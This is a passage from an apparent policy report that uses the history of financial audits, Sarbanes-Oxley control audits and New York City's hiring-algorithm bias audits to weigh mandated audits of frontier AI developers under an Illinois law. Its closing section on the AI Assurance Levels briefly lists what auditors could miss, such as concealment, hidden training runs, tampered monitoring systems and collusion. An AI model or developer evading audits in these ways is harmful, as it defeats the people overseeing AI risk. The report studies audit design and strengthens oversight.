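The historical data show whether a company had an audit and what the auditor wrote, but they reveal little about the quality of the work. McKesson & Robbins had a leading auditor and a clean report, so these measures would count its audit as a success. The New York Stock Exchange required some of the "voluntary" audits as a condition of listing, and Bourveau and colleagues accept that the threat of regulation may have encouraged accountants to organise. Their data end in 1940, before the SEC's new reporting rule and the standards of 1948.

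The mandate gave accountants a protected market. The PCAOB's *Remarks to the Council of Institutional Investors Informal Accounting and Auditing Group* notes that a company can raise money from the public without hiring a lawyer or an underwriter, but must hire an independent accountant. The mandate also meant that McKesson's false accounts were on file with the SEC, which could call witnesses and ask other firms what they would have done. The scandal might still have changed practice without the SEC, since the Institute reported strong demand for reform from investors and lenders. But the SEC took 4,587 pages of public testimony about how auditors worked, and then required every auditor to refer to standards that the profession had not yet defined.

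Accountants still wrote most of the rules. In a 1959 speech, the SEC described its main accounting regulation as little more than a codification of the best practices of leading accountants. In the later published version of the historical study, Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude that early regulation seemed mostly to codify what the profession already did. They apply this history to audits of companies' environmental and social claims, another young field. ESSEC Knowledge, a business school's magazine, draws the lesson that regulators should let good practice develop before they impose rules.

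McKesson & Robbins complicates that lesson. Inspecting stock and confirming debts were already good practice, and many accountants recommended them, but they remained optional until 1939, partly because clients could object to the cost or, like Coster, ask the auditor to skip them. The case is also relevant to lock-in, since a weaker method persisted after a better one was available. The weaker method was older than the mandate, so the law did not cause its adoption, but the law left it in place for five years. The profession then changed it within five months of the scandal.

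### Britain's three changes of course

In Britain, the Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required companies registered under it to appoint auditors. The country had no professional body of accountants at the time, and auditors did not have to be accountants. In 1856 Parliament made audits optional, including them only in a set of model rules that a company could adopt or change. It made them compulsory again for registered companies in 1900.

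Britain's 1844 law came closer than the American Acts to mandating audits without a profession to perform them, and it lasted only twelve years. Accountants formed their main professional bodies after 1856, while most companies were free to go without an audit. Legal duties still helped accountants in some industries, as with the railway law of 1868. British experience therefore shows that a profession can grow without a general mandate, though not that it grows best without any mandates.

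In *Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm* (1983), the economists Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman traced audits back to medieval English merchant guilds and made the broader argument that audits arise because they are useful to the people who pay for them. Investors who cannot watch a company's managers will hesitate to invest, or will offer less for the shares. The managers can reduce this distrust by hiring an independent person to check the accounts. On this view, laws that require audits mostly confirm what owners and managers would have chosen anyway.

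### What carries over to frontier AI

US auditors worked for decades without a recognised standard, including fifteen years under a federal mandate, so audits are possible without one. A regulator can also make a vague phrase usable by explaining it, as the SEC did in 1941 when it required auditors to refer to generally accepted auditing standards. Illinois has borrowed almost the same phrase for AI without explaining it. The official guidance that the NYU Stern centre suggested could explain the phrase by referring auditors to existing professional standards and to the methods that experienced evaluators ordinarily use.

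An AI auditor who checks a developer's test reports against the developer's own logs may be comparing one company document with another, as Price Waterhouse did at McKesson & Robbins. To confirm the results independently, the auditor would ask an outside laboratory directly whether it tested the released model, or rerun a sample of the tests. Auditors may also need to bring in specialists. Time magazine reported that after the McKesson & Robbins fraud, the whiskey company Schenley hired consulting engineers to verify that its $44 million of stock existed, because its directors did not expect accountants to know much about whiskey.

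But a barrel of whiskey is much easier to verify than a safety claim. The engineers could inspect the barrels, and a customer could confirm a debt in writing. An AI auditor can similarly establish some facts, such as the date of a test or the version of a model, but has nothing equivalent to count when estimating the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. The history of financial audits therefore supports compliance audits much more than judgements of whether safeguards are adequate. Even financial auditors, who had agreed units for expressing valuations, insisted that valuations were matters of opinion.

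Congress could also rely on an existing profession. Carter could point to 15,000 qualified people and to audits at most large companies, whereas the skills for an AI audit are still divided between accounting firms and evaluation firms. Financial auditors also had many more clients. Bourveau and colleagues found that public companies tended to choose auditors who had many clients and depended little on any one of them, which is a sign of independence. A specialist in frontier AI could hardly build such a client base because there are so few developers to audit.

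AI tests also go out of date much faster than financial audit procedures. The rule that accountants attend stock counts stayed useful for decades because warehouses did not change much. If AI auditors took fifteen years to agree on standards, the models they had started with would be long obsolete. Broad standards like those of 1948 could outlast any particular test, but someone would have to keep revising the procedures for applying them.

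Even if Congress could have left financial audits to the market in 1933, that would be weak evidence that the market will supply enough audits of catastrophic AI risk. Companies bought financial audits before the law required them because their investors wanted reliable accounts and could withhold money. Many of the people a dangerous model could harm are neither investors in its developer nor its customers, so they have no such power.

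## Internal control audits under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 404(a) requires the managers of a public company to report each year on whether its internal controls over financial reporting work. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to examine those controls and give an opinion on them, as well as on the accounts. This audit of controls is closer to an AI governance audit than anything Congress required in the 1930s, because the auditor judges how the company operates as well as the figures it publishes.

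Congress again required audits before a standard for them existed, but this time it also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). According to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, the Act directed the board to set the rules for auditors' work on internal controls.

### What the auditor examines

Suppose a company sells industrial machines and pays its sales staff bonuses for meeting annual targets. The bonuses give staff a reason to record sales that no customer has agreed to. The company guards against this with a control, which is a requirement that someone in its finance department match every sale above $100,000 with a signed contract and a delivery record before the sale enters the accounts.

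The auditor first does a "walkthrough", following one sale from the customer's order to the published accounts and asking employees what they do at each step. The auditor might learn that a sales manager can bypass the finance check in the last week of the year. The auditor then tests the control, perhaps by picking 40 large sales and looking for evidence that the finance department checked each one in time.

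If the finance department skipped nine of the 40 checks, the control is deficient. The auditor then looks for another control that would catch the same error, such as a monthly comparison of recorded sales with cash received, and tests that too. If no other control would catch it, the company may have a "material weakness", which under the 2004 standard meant at least a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss an error large enough to matter to investors. If it does, the auditor must report that the controls are ineffective, even if every figure in the accounts is correct.

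Section 404 does not force the company to fix the weakness. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, points out that a 1977 law already required public companies to have adequate controls. Section 404 added disclosure and relied on investors and the threat of lawsuits to push companies to fix their controls.

A frontier developer could have a similar control, such as a rule that nobody may release a model until the responsible executive has seen the bioweapon test results for that exact version. An auditor could follow one model through the process and then check the year's other releases. The auditor could define a material weakness as a flaw in the controls that creates a reasonable possibility that the company would break a specific promise in its framework without noticing. But these controls would mostly help the developer keep its own promises,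 which may be weak, whereas the controls tested in a financial audit help a company follow accounting principles it did not write.

### The first audits

In 2003 the SEC required larger public companies to have the audits starting with fiscal years ending in mid-June 2004, and it later postponed the start to mid-November. The PCAOB proposed an audit standard in October 2003 and adopted the final text, Auditing Standard No. 2, in March 2004. Auditors then had about eight months before the first of those fiscal years ended. The PCAOB was still being built, and its staff grew from about 140 to 260 that year, according to a PCAOB (2005) speech.

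Many companies wrote down their controls for the first time in 2004, although the law had required them to have controls since 1977. They often finished late, so auditors had to plan their work before the controls were settled. Too few people were trained to test controls, even though the accounting profession already audited the accounts of every company involved.

Companies complained about the cost and detail of the audits, and the PCAOB's inspectors confirmed much of what they said. The PCAOB's *Report on the Initial Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2* (2005) drew partly on inspections of a limited selection of the first audits. In most of them, the auditors tested low-risk and high-risk areas in much the same way, so they spent too much time on routine matters and sometimes too little on high-risk ones. Most auditors also treated the control audit and the audit of the accounts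 as separate projects. Some found an error in the accounts but did not reconsider how risky the related controls were. Others discovered a weak control late in the year and accepted the managers' word that another control made up for it.

The inspectors thought the audit firms' standardised tools had contributed to these problems. The board accepted that such tools make audits more consistent but warned that using them without judgement could turn an audit into "an exercise in rules-based compliance". Nine firms, for example, had jointly developed a method for rating how serious a deficiency was, using terms such as "upper limit deviation rate". The method made different teams' ratings more consistent, but its apparent precision may have led some auditors to apply simple numerical cut-offs when they needed to weigh the circumstances.

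Firms had also begun building their methods before the board finished the standard. The 2003 draft sorted controls into three groups, which determined how far an auditor could rely on checks by other people, such as the company's own staff. The board dropped the groups from the final standard, but most firms' methods in 2004 still used something similar, which is a small example of lock-in.

The audits still uncovered real problems. According to an early count in Accounting Today's *PCAOB*, auditors found ineffective controls at more than one in eight of the companies they had examined under the new rules. Coates and Srinivasan describe a study of 733 companies that disclosed a material weakness in the three years ending in 2006. Within a year, 59 percent had fixed it, although 30 percent were still reporting the same weakness after three years. Some companies would presumably have fixed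 their controls anyway, but these figures suggest that audits under an immature standard can do more than produce paperwork.

### From Auditing Standard No. 2 to No. 5

The PCAOB began correcting auditors before it replaced the standard. Its staff published 26 questions and answers in June 2004 and three more sets by January 2005. In May 2005 the board issued its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2*, which urged auditors to combine the two audits and concentrate on the biggest risks. The SEC also issued guidance. Accounting Today's *Auditors, issuers struggle with 404* quotes David Richards, president of the Institute of Internal Auditors, complaining that the SEC's guidance came in the middle of 2005, when many companies had already started that year's work and it was too late for them to change their approach.

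On 25 July 2007, the PCAOB announced that the SEC had approved Auditing Standard No. 5 as the replacement (PCAOB, 2007). It applied to fiscal years ending on or after 15 November 2007, three years after the first audits. Under the new standard, the machine company's auditor could start with the controls that affected the whole company, concentrate on year-end sales, and do less work on routine payments. The auditor could also rely more on work by the company's own staff, adjust the testing to the company's size, and replace some walkthroughs with other methods.

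It is hard to tell how much of the early trouble came from the text of the old standard. In its 2005 report, the PCAOB said that Auditing Standard No. 2 already encouraged auditors to work from the top down and combine the two audits, and it blamed much of the waste on tight deadlines and inexperience. If the board was right, a later start might have produced better first audits under the same text. But inspecting audits showed the board which instructions auditors misread, and those inspections could not have happened before audits began.

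Revision also risked weakening the audits, because companies that wanted cheaper audits had lobbied for it. The available evidence suggests that the board did not simply weaken them. One study reviewed by Coates and Srinivasan found that audit fees fell on average after the change and matched each client's fraud risk more closely. However, fees are only an indirect sign of quality and do not show whether auditors missed more weaknesses.

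### What the audits cost

The main cost evidence comes from a survey by the SEC (2009). Its economists listed 8,215 public companies and invited executives to answer online in December 2008 and January 2009. They received 3,138 responses from about 35 percent of the listed companies, some of which responded more than once. The economists asked about costs before and after the 2007 reforms, which included Auditing Standard No. 5 and new SEC guidance for managers. The table covers companies subject to both parts of section 404.

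| Cost per company | Before the reforms | After the reforms | Expected for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean total cost | $2.87 million | $2.33 million | $2.03 million |
| Median total cost | $1.19 million | $1.04 million | $905,000 |
| Median audit fee for the control audit | $358,000 | $311,000 | $275,000 |

The total includes the managers' own assessment as well as the outside audit. The largest part was company staff time, which respondents estimated in hours and the economists valued at $121 an hour. Auditors told the SEC that they did not usually bill separately for the control audit, so the audit fees are partly guesses. But the respondents resembled the companies on the original list, which makes it less likely that only the most dissatisfied replied.

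Some of the saving would have happened under the old standard. Earlier surveys found that costs fell by 15 to 40 percent from the first year to the second, when Auditing Standard No. 2 was still in force. Companies facing their first control audit offer a better test of the new standard, because they had no earlier experience of one. A working paper by William Kinney and Marcy Shepardson, which the SEC economists cite, found that a first control audit raised a company's audit fees by an average of 114 percent in 2004, 100 percent in 2005 and 91 percent in 2006. In 2007, under the new standard, the increase was 54 percent. This suggests that the new standard did reduce auditors' fees. The SEC's survey, however, found no statistically significant fall in the mean total cost of first-year compliance.

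Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies just above and just below a size threshold instead of relying on companies' own estimates. Companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million could delay compliance. The two groups were otherwise similar, so a difference between them probably came from section 404. According to Coates and Srinivasan, section 404 raised audit fees by 86 percent for companies that had to comply in 2004, or about $528,000 for the average company in the comparison. These companies also reported their profits more cautiously, which Iliev counted as a benefit. But the value of small companies fell on balance, and share prices rose when the SEC extended the deadline for companies that did not yet have to comply.

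This is the best evidence that an early control audit can cost more than it is worth, at least to the owners of a small company. It covers the most expensive year under a standard that the PCAOB later replaced, and Coates and Srinivasan warn against applying the finding to large companies. A company's share price also doesn't reflect benefits to others, such as investors who trust the market more because other companies' controls have improved.

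### What the audits achieved

In the SEC's survey of executives, 73 percent of those who answered thought that section 404 had improved their company's controls, and 48 percent thought it had improved their company's ability to prevent or detect fraud. Most saw no effect on their ability to raise money. In an optional part of the survey, a majority judged that the costs outweighed the benefits, though opinions improved after 2007. SEC staff also interviewed 30 people who use company accounts, such as lenders and analysts. They generally valued the auditor's opinion on controls because it imposed discipline on managers, and most thought that the benefits had not changed much over time.

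The record on finding weaknesses in time is less impressive. In a study cited by Coates and Srinivasan, only 32.4 percent of companies that had to make a material correction to their accounts had reported a material weakness beforehand. Not every correction results from bad controls, but the gap is large. The share of companies whose auditors judged their controls ineffective also fell from 16.9 percent in 2005 to 2.4 percent in 2010. The decline could mean that companies improved their controls or that auditors became less demanding.

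During the financial crisis, several banks failed or needed rescue soon after their auditors had approved their accounts and controls. Bear Stearns received a clean report in late January 2008 and collapsed in mid-March. A bank can have good controls over its accounts and still take on more risk than it can survive, so a clean opinion on controls did not mean that the bank was sound. Some of the banks' accounts were also open to question, which is a more direct criticism of their auditors.

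Coates and Srinivasan conclude that researchers cannot yet tell whether the Act as a whole did more good than harm. Financial reporting improved after 2002, but almost every large public company came under the Act at once, so researchers had no comparable group outside it. Stock exchanges also changed their rules and the SEC became more active in the same years. The effects of a mandate covering every large frontier developer from the same day would be hard to measure for the same reason.

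### The companies that kept waiting

The SEC first told companies below the $75 million line to comply from fiscal years ending in April 2005, then postponed the date several times. Their managers began assessing controls themselves at the end of 2007, but the companies did not yet need an outside audit. In 2008, according to The Accountant, the SEC proposed delaying the audits another year, to fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2009, to finish its study of costs. It published the study in autumn 2009 and, as Faegre Drinker (2009) reported that October, postponed the audits again. Congress made the exemption permanent in the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010.

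By 2010 the audit standard was no longer the obstacle. Auditing Standard No. 5 had been in use since 2007 and included provisions for adjusting the work to smaller companies. In September 2009 the PCAOB reported that, in the first year under the standard, auditors had generally made progress in using judgement and cutting unnecessary tests. A small company in 2010 would have faced a better audit than large companies had in 2004. But the requirement had been delayed for about five years, which gave opponents time to turn the postponement into an exemption.

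The exemption may still have been right. Some compliance costs are the same whatever a company's size, so small companies paid more in proportion to their assets. Iliev's results suggest that their owners were better off without the duty. But according to a study cited by Coates and Srinivasan, some companies that might have outgrown the exemption took steps to stay below the line. The cost argument would be much weaker for an AI developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the Illinois threshold.

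The exempt group kept growing. In 2012 Congress gave most newly public companies up to five years before their first control audit. Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026) explains that in May 2026 the SEC proposed to require the audits only of companies whose publicly traded shares had been worth at least $2 billion for two years in a row. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who wrote to the SEC to oppose the proposal in its current form, calculated from the SEC's figures that about 81 percent of the US companies the agency analysed would then need no control audit, including those already exempt. Georgiev objected that Congress had meant the delay for new companies to be temporary, and that the proposal would make exemption the permanent default for most companies. In late October, opponents were still urging the SEC to reconsider.

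Large companies therefore had audits that were immature at first and later improved, while most small companies were never required to have one. This supports starting with the companies that can best afford audits, because auditors learned things in the first rounds that would have made later ones cheaper. It also suggests that if lawmakers postpone an audit requirement until standards improve, it may never take effect, even after they do.

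### Why the PCAOB could revise the standard

Auditors had followed weak methods for years before the McKesson & Robbins fraud forced a change. Sarbanes-Oxley control audits improved without a comparable scandal, largely because the PCAOB both inspected audit firms and wrote the standard they followed. It could read the firms' working papers and training materials, question their leaders, and discipline them. It could then use what it learned about what had gone wrong to change the rules, subject to the SEC's approval.

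In 2005 the board's inspectors reviewed parts of more than 365 audits by the nine largest firms, including some of the new control audits. They saw the same mistakes at different firms, which a single auditor or client could not have known. The inspectors discussed their findings with the firms during the inspections, and the large firms they met that summer said they had already changed their methods and training. Companies' complaints put pressure on the board to act, but complaints alone would have given it a one-sided picture, because a company is more likely to object to too much testing than to too little.

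The board also had some independence. Fees on public companies and audit firms funded it, so it did not depend on Congress for an annual budget, and only two of its five members could be accountants. The part-time body that oversaw auditors before 2002 had little authority and was dominated by the audit firms. After the PCAOB took over, about half of the 1,233 small audit firms that had worked for public companies left the market. Researchers who studied these exits found that the departing firms had done poorer work on average, and attributed the exits to the threat of inspection.

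Illinois has given no one this combination of powers over AI audits. Outsiders will be able to compare the redacted public reports, but they won't see the auditors' working papers, the kind of record that revealed most of the faults in the first control audits. A state inspector would cover only a few frontier developers, so it couldn't find patterns like those the PCAOB found across hundreds of audits, but it could examine every audit in full.

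## New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers to have certain hiring software tested every year, although auditors had no agreed method for these tests when the City Council passed the law. Few employers have published an audit since, and many of the published audits are poor. Immature methods explain little of the shortage of published audits and only part of their poor quality, though critics of early mandates could cite both problems.

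### What the law requires

An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. The duty falls on employers, although most license these tools from outside vendors.

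The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2023, but the city needed two rounds of public comment to write the detailed rules and did not begin enforcing it until 5 July 2023. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out how the audits work.

The law covers tools that use machine learning or a similar technique to score, rank or recommend people, and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The department reads that phrase narrowly, as applying only when an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a software score and an interview equal weight doesn't need an audit.

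The auditor must be capable of "objective and impartial judgment". The rule excludes anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and anyone who works for or has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. It does not require a licence or any particular training.

### The impact ratio

The main calculation in the audit is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 30 percent divided by 40 percent, or 0.75. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

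The department took this approach from federal hiring guidelines. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.75 can keep using it after publishing the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply.

The ratio does not show why the women did worse or whether the tool chose people who could do the job. The required audit also leaves out age and disability. The ratio can mislead in several ways even as a measure of unequal selection by sex or race.

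Applicants often do not state their sex or race, and the auditor leaves those who don't out of the calculation. Suppose another 50 people applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the true ratio would be 0.5. If they were all women and the tool selected them, women would have done better than men.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, a ratio of 1. An employer that interviews only the top 20 applicants might still select 16 men and four women, a ratio of 0.25 that the required audit would not reveal.

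The ratio is unstable for small groups. In one of the department's worked examples, three of 12 Asian women score above the median on a test of "culture fit", which gives them a ratio of 0.33. One more high score would raise it to 0.44. The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but this often hides the results for Indigenous applicants.

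### Why so few employers published audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

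These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell which explanation is true. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two employers that use the same software can reach different conclusions about whether the law applies, because coverage depends on how much weight each gives to the software's score.

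The narrow definition resulted partly from lobbying. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on an analysis of the public comments on the draft rules and interviews with 17 experts and practitioners, mostly auditors. Software vendors asked for narrower wording, while civil society groups wanted to remove the "substantially assist" test because it would let employers exempt themselves.

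Employers also had a reason to break the rules knowingly, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue them for discrimination. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

A mature audit standard would not have made employers hire an auditor if they believed they were exempt, or publish reports their lawyers wanted to keep private. Wright and colleagues do list one possible explanation that fits the critics' case. Some employers may still have been looking for an auditor in the new auditing industry, though the researchers could not tell how many.

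### Weak enforcement and the changes of 2026

The department relied on complaints to find violations, but applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain. It received two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post. In September 2024, Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that the city had brought no enforcement actions. Even so, some employers had stopped using the tools.

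In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called the department's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that among 32 companies, the department had found one case of non-compliance, while the state's reviewers found 17 possible cases. The reviewers applied the existing rules, so the department could have found more possible violations without a better audit standard.

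DCI Consulting, which conducts audits under the law, reports in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The department also has a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission and has more money and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's plans for AI emphasise enforcing existing laws. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Stronger enforcement could make many more audits public, but it would not improve their quality.

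### Faults in the audits themselves

The best evidence for the critics comes from the audits that employers and vendors did publish. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the published audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports by 11 auditors, covering 116 audits of particular tools and jobs.

Writing a simple formula into the rules was not enough to make the audits repeatable, because auditors applied it inconsistently. The impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor compares each group with the group with the highest selection rate, but 54 percent of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1. The auditors had disagreed about which groups to include when choosing the comparison group.

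The choice of data caused more serious problems. Auditors may use "test data" when an employer has too little real data, and they did so in 16 percent of the reports. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random, so their audits did not measure how a tool treats real people. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

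In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all the unknown applicants belonged to a single group, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the more realistic assumption that they had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, the figure was 28 percent. One auditor gave false assurance by announcing that tools had "passed" when it didn't know the race or sex of most applicants.

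Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios among 386 in a smaller, earlier sample. The two figures are not directly comparable because the first counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53 percent.

The auditors who spoke to Groves and colleagues described similar gaps in method. One said the city's guidance almost ignored sampling, so a dishonest auditor could easily pick data that gave "stellar results". Some auditors guessed applicants' race or gender from their names, although the rules prohibit this. The auditors also disagreed about whether they could advise a client on fixing a biased tool and remain independent.

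The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, raised this problem in its comments on the draft rules, telling the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection that the law defined the impact ratio but not the procedures for an adequate audit. Cen and Alur (2024) likewise note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the final rules leave auditors or a standards body to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

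A later start could have given the department time to write guidance on sampling, test data and missing information. It would have done less to improve auditors' access to vendors' data, because vendors often resisted sharing it and the law imposes no audit duty on them. The department itself chose to use the median, and it could change that without waiting for the profession to agree on a standard.

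### Did better auditors and methods follow?

An auditing trade developed. By late 2024, three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI, had produced more than half of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found. Other firms sold help with preparing for an audit, and some used the law to interest clients in broader advice on responsible AI. The large management consultancies had not entered the market when Groves and colleagues did their interviews. The growth of this trade supports the claim that a mandate draws in auditors, although bias audits need statistical skills that were already common.

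Some of these firms also worked on better methods. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe problems they found with the law's metrics and data requirements, and software their firm, Eticas, built to automate the audits. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practitioners who had worked under the law, proposes a fuller method because compliance auditing of algorithms "lacks defined norms and standardized practices".

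The published audits showed little sign of improvement. Of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 had a successor in 2024, and almost all of the new reports used the same auditor and the same type of data. Some employers replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, which made it harder to compare them. The city does not keep a public collection of the reports.

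The metric has hardly changed either. The department switched the calculation for scoring tools from the average to the median while drafting the rules, which caused delays and extra work for at least one auditor. The city's codified rules still contain the formula and worked examples that the department adopted in April 2023, although researchers had proposed alternatives that better reflect employers' cut-off scores. This is a mild case of lock-in, whereas the PCAOB replaced its standard for control audits three years after the first such audits, using what its inspectors had learned.

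One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees compared the law to a first pancake, which is usually bad but makes the later ones better. The comparison works only if someone adjusts the method after the first results. The auditors and researchers have proposed adjustments, but the city has not yet made them.

### How far the results apply to frontier developers

The conditions in New York differ from those that auditors will face under the Illinois law.

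| Feature | New York City employers | Large frontier developers in Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool | Depends on computing power and revenue |
| Number of companies | Potentially thousands | A handful |
| Access to the system | The employer often has to persuade a vendor | The developer built the model and must provide the necessary materials |
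| What the auditor measures against | A formula set by the city | Largely the developer's own promises |
| Required conclusion | None | Whether the developer substantially complied |

Low rates of publication in New York are therefore weak evidence that frontier developers will ignore an audit duty. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue and a well-known model can't easily claim to be exempt, and the Attorney General could check every covered company's website in an afternoon. Developers' discretion is in how they word their frameworks, and vague wording could protect them much as the words "substantially assist" protect an employer.

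The faults in the audits themselves are more worrying. New York's auditors disagreed about how to apply a one-line formula, and frontier auditors will work with much less precise criteria. Frontier auditors could also make similar mistakes. Testing an early version of a model instead of the released one would be like using invented applicants, and leaving long conversations out of a bioweapon test would be like using a median instead of the employer's real cut-off. Illinois could reduce these risks before 2028 by issuing guidance on which version to audit, how to sample records, and how to report missing evidence.

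## Voluntary audits of frontier AI developers

The case for waiting until audit standards mature assumes that they will develop without a mandate. They would most likely develop through the outside assessments that frontier developers already accept voluntarily. These assessments grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, but most of them test models or review a developer's own arguments about risk. Few resemble the compliance audit that Illinois will require, so several more years of them might not produce the standards that NetChoice wants.

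### The AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed plan for such audits. In their definition, auditors verify a developer's claims and evaluate its practices against relevant standards, with "deep, secure access to non-public information". The risks covered include deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

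The plan calls for auditing the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead readers about the rest. For example, an auditor might correctly report that the public version of a model refuses to help with bioweapons, while the company's staff use a more capable version with weaker safeguards.

The four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusion. At higher levels, auditors have more access, spend more time and rely less on what the company tells them.

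| Level | Typical length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Several months or more | A partial view inside key systems, samples of test logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems in areas not sampled, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
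| 3: high | Several years | The inner workings of all models, training data, any process or decision | Collusion, tampered monitoring systems, compromised hardware |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Everything in level 3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | New methods of evasion, unknown flaws in cryptography |

At level 1, an auditor of the developer that promised to run a bioweapon test before each release could probe the model for dangerous knowledge and read the company's testing policy, but would largely take the company's word that staff had followed it. At level 2, the auditor would rerun a sample of the company's tests, check that the audited model was the one customers use, and read the records of the release decision. An Illinois auditor, who must report on substantial compliance and internal controls, would need something close to level 2. Brundage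 and colleagues accept that level 1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

They recommend level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. When they wrote, level 1 was the highest level anyone had achieved. They expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if the industry invested in standard methods and ways to protect confidential material, while levels 3 and 4 still needed research. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1 and $1 million or more for level 2. A company above the Illinois revenue threshold could afford either.

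The levels give auditors and readers shared terms, but they are not an audit standard. Two auditors could both report at level 2 after sampling very different numbers of test logs. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage acknowledged that the plan was "only a vision" and that real standards would need much more detail.

### What AVERI does

Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, co-founded the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025 and launched it in January 2026. AVERI researches audit methods, builds tools and runs pilots. It also campaigns for laws and market incentives that would make developers accept audits. The Decoder reports that it raised $7.5 million. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of their models.

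AVERI does not intend to become a regular auditor. As *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* points out, this leaves open who will do the audits and on what basis. AVERI's staff helped write AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, of which AVERI is a founding member. Brundage called it an early "bronze standard". He wanted a more detailed standard that would settle, for example, when a company should show auditors how it trained a model and whether auditors should work on company laptops.

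In the summer of 2026, AVERI ran a pilot with Google DeepMind to test a model without revealing the test questions to the company or the model to the testers. When outsiders send questions to a company's model in the usual way, the company can see them and could train future models on them, but if it hands over the model instead, it risks theft. Google DeepMind (2026) described the pilot as the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model.

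MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a news digest, describes how AVERI evaluated Google's model. Both organizations approved the software in advance. The model and AVERI's encrypted questions then went into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own questions.

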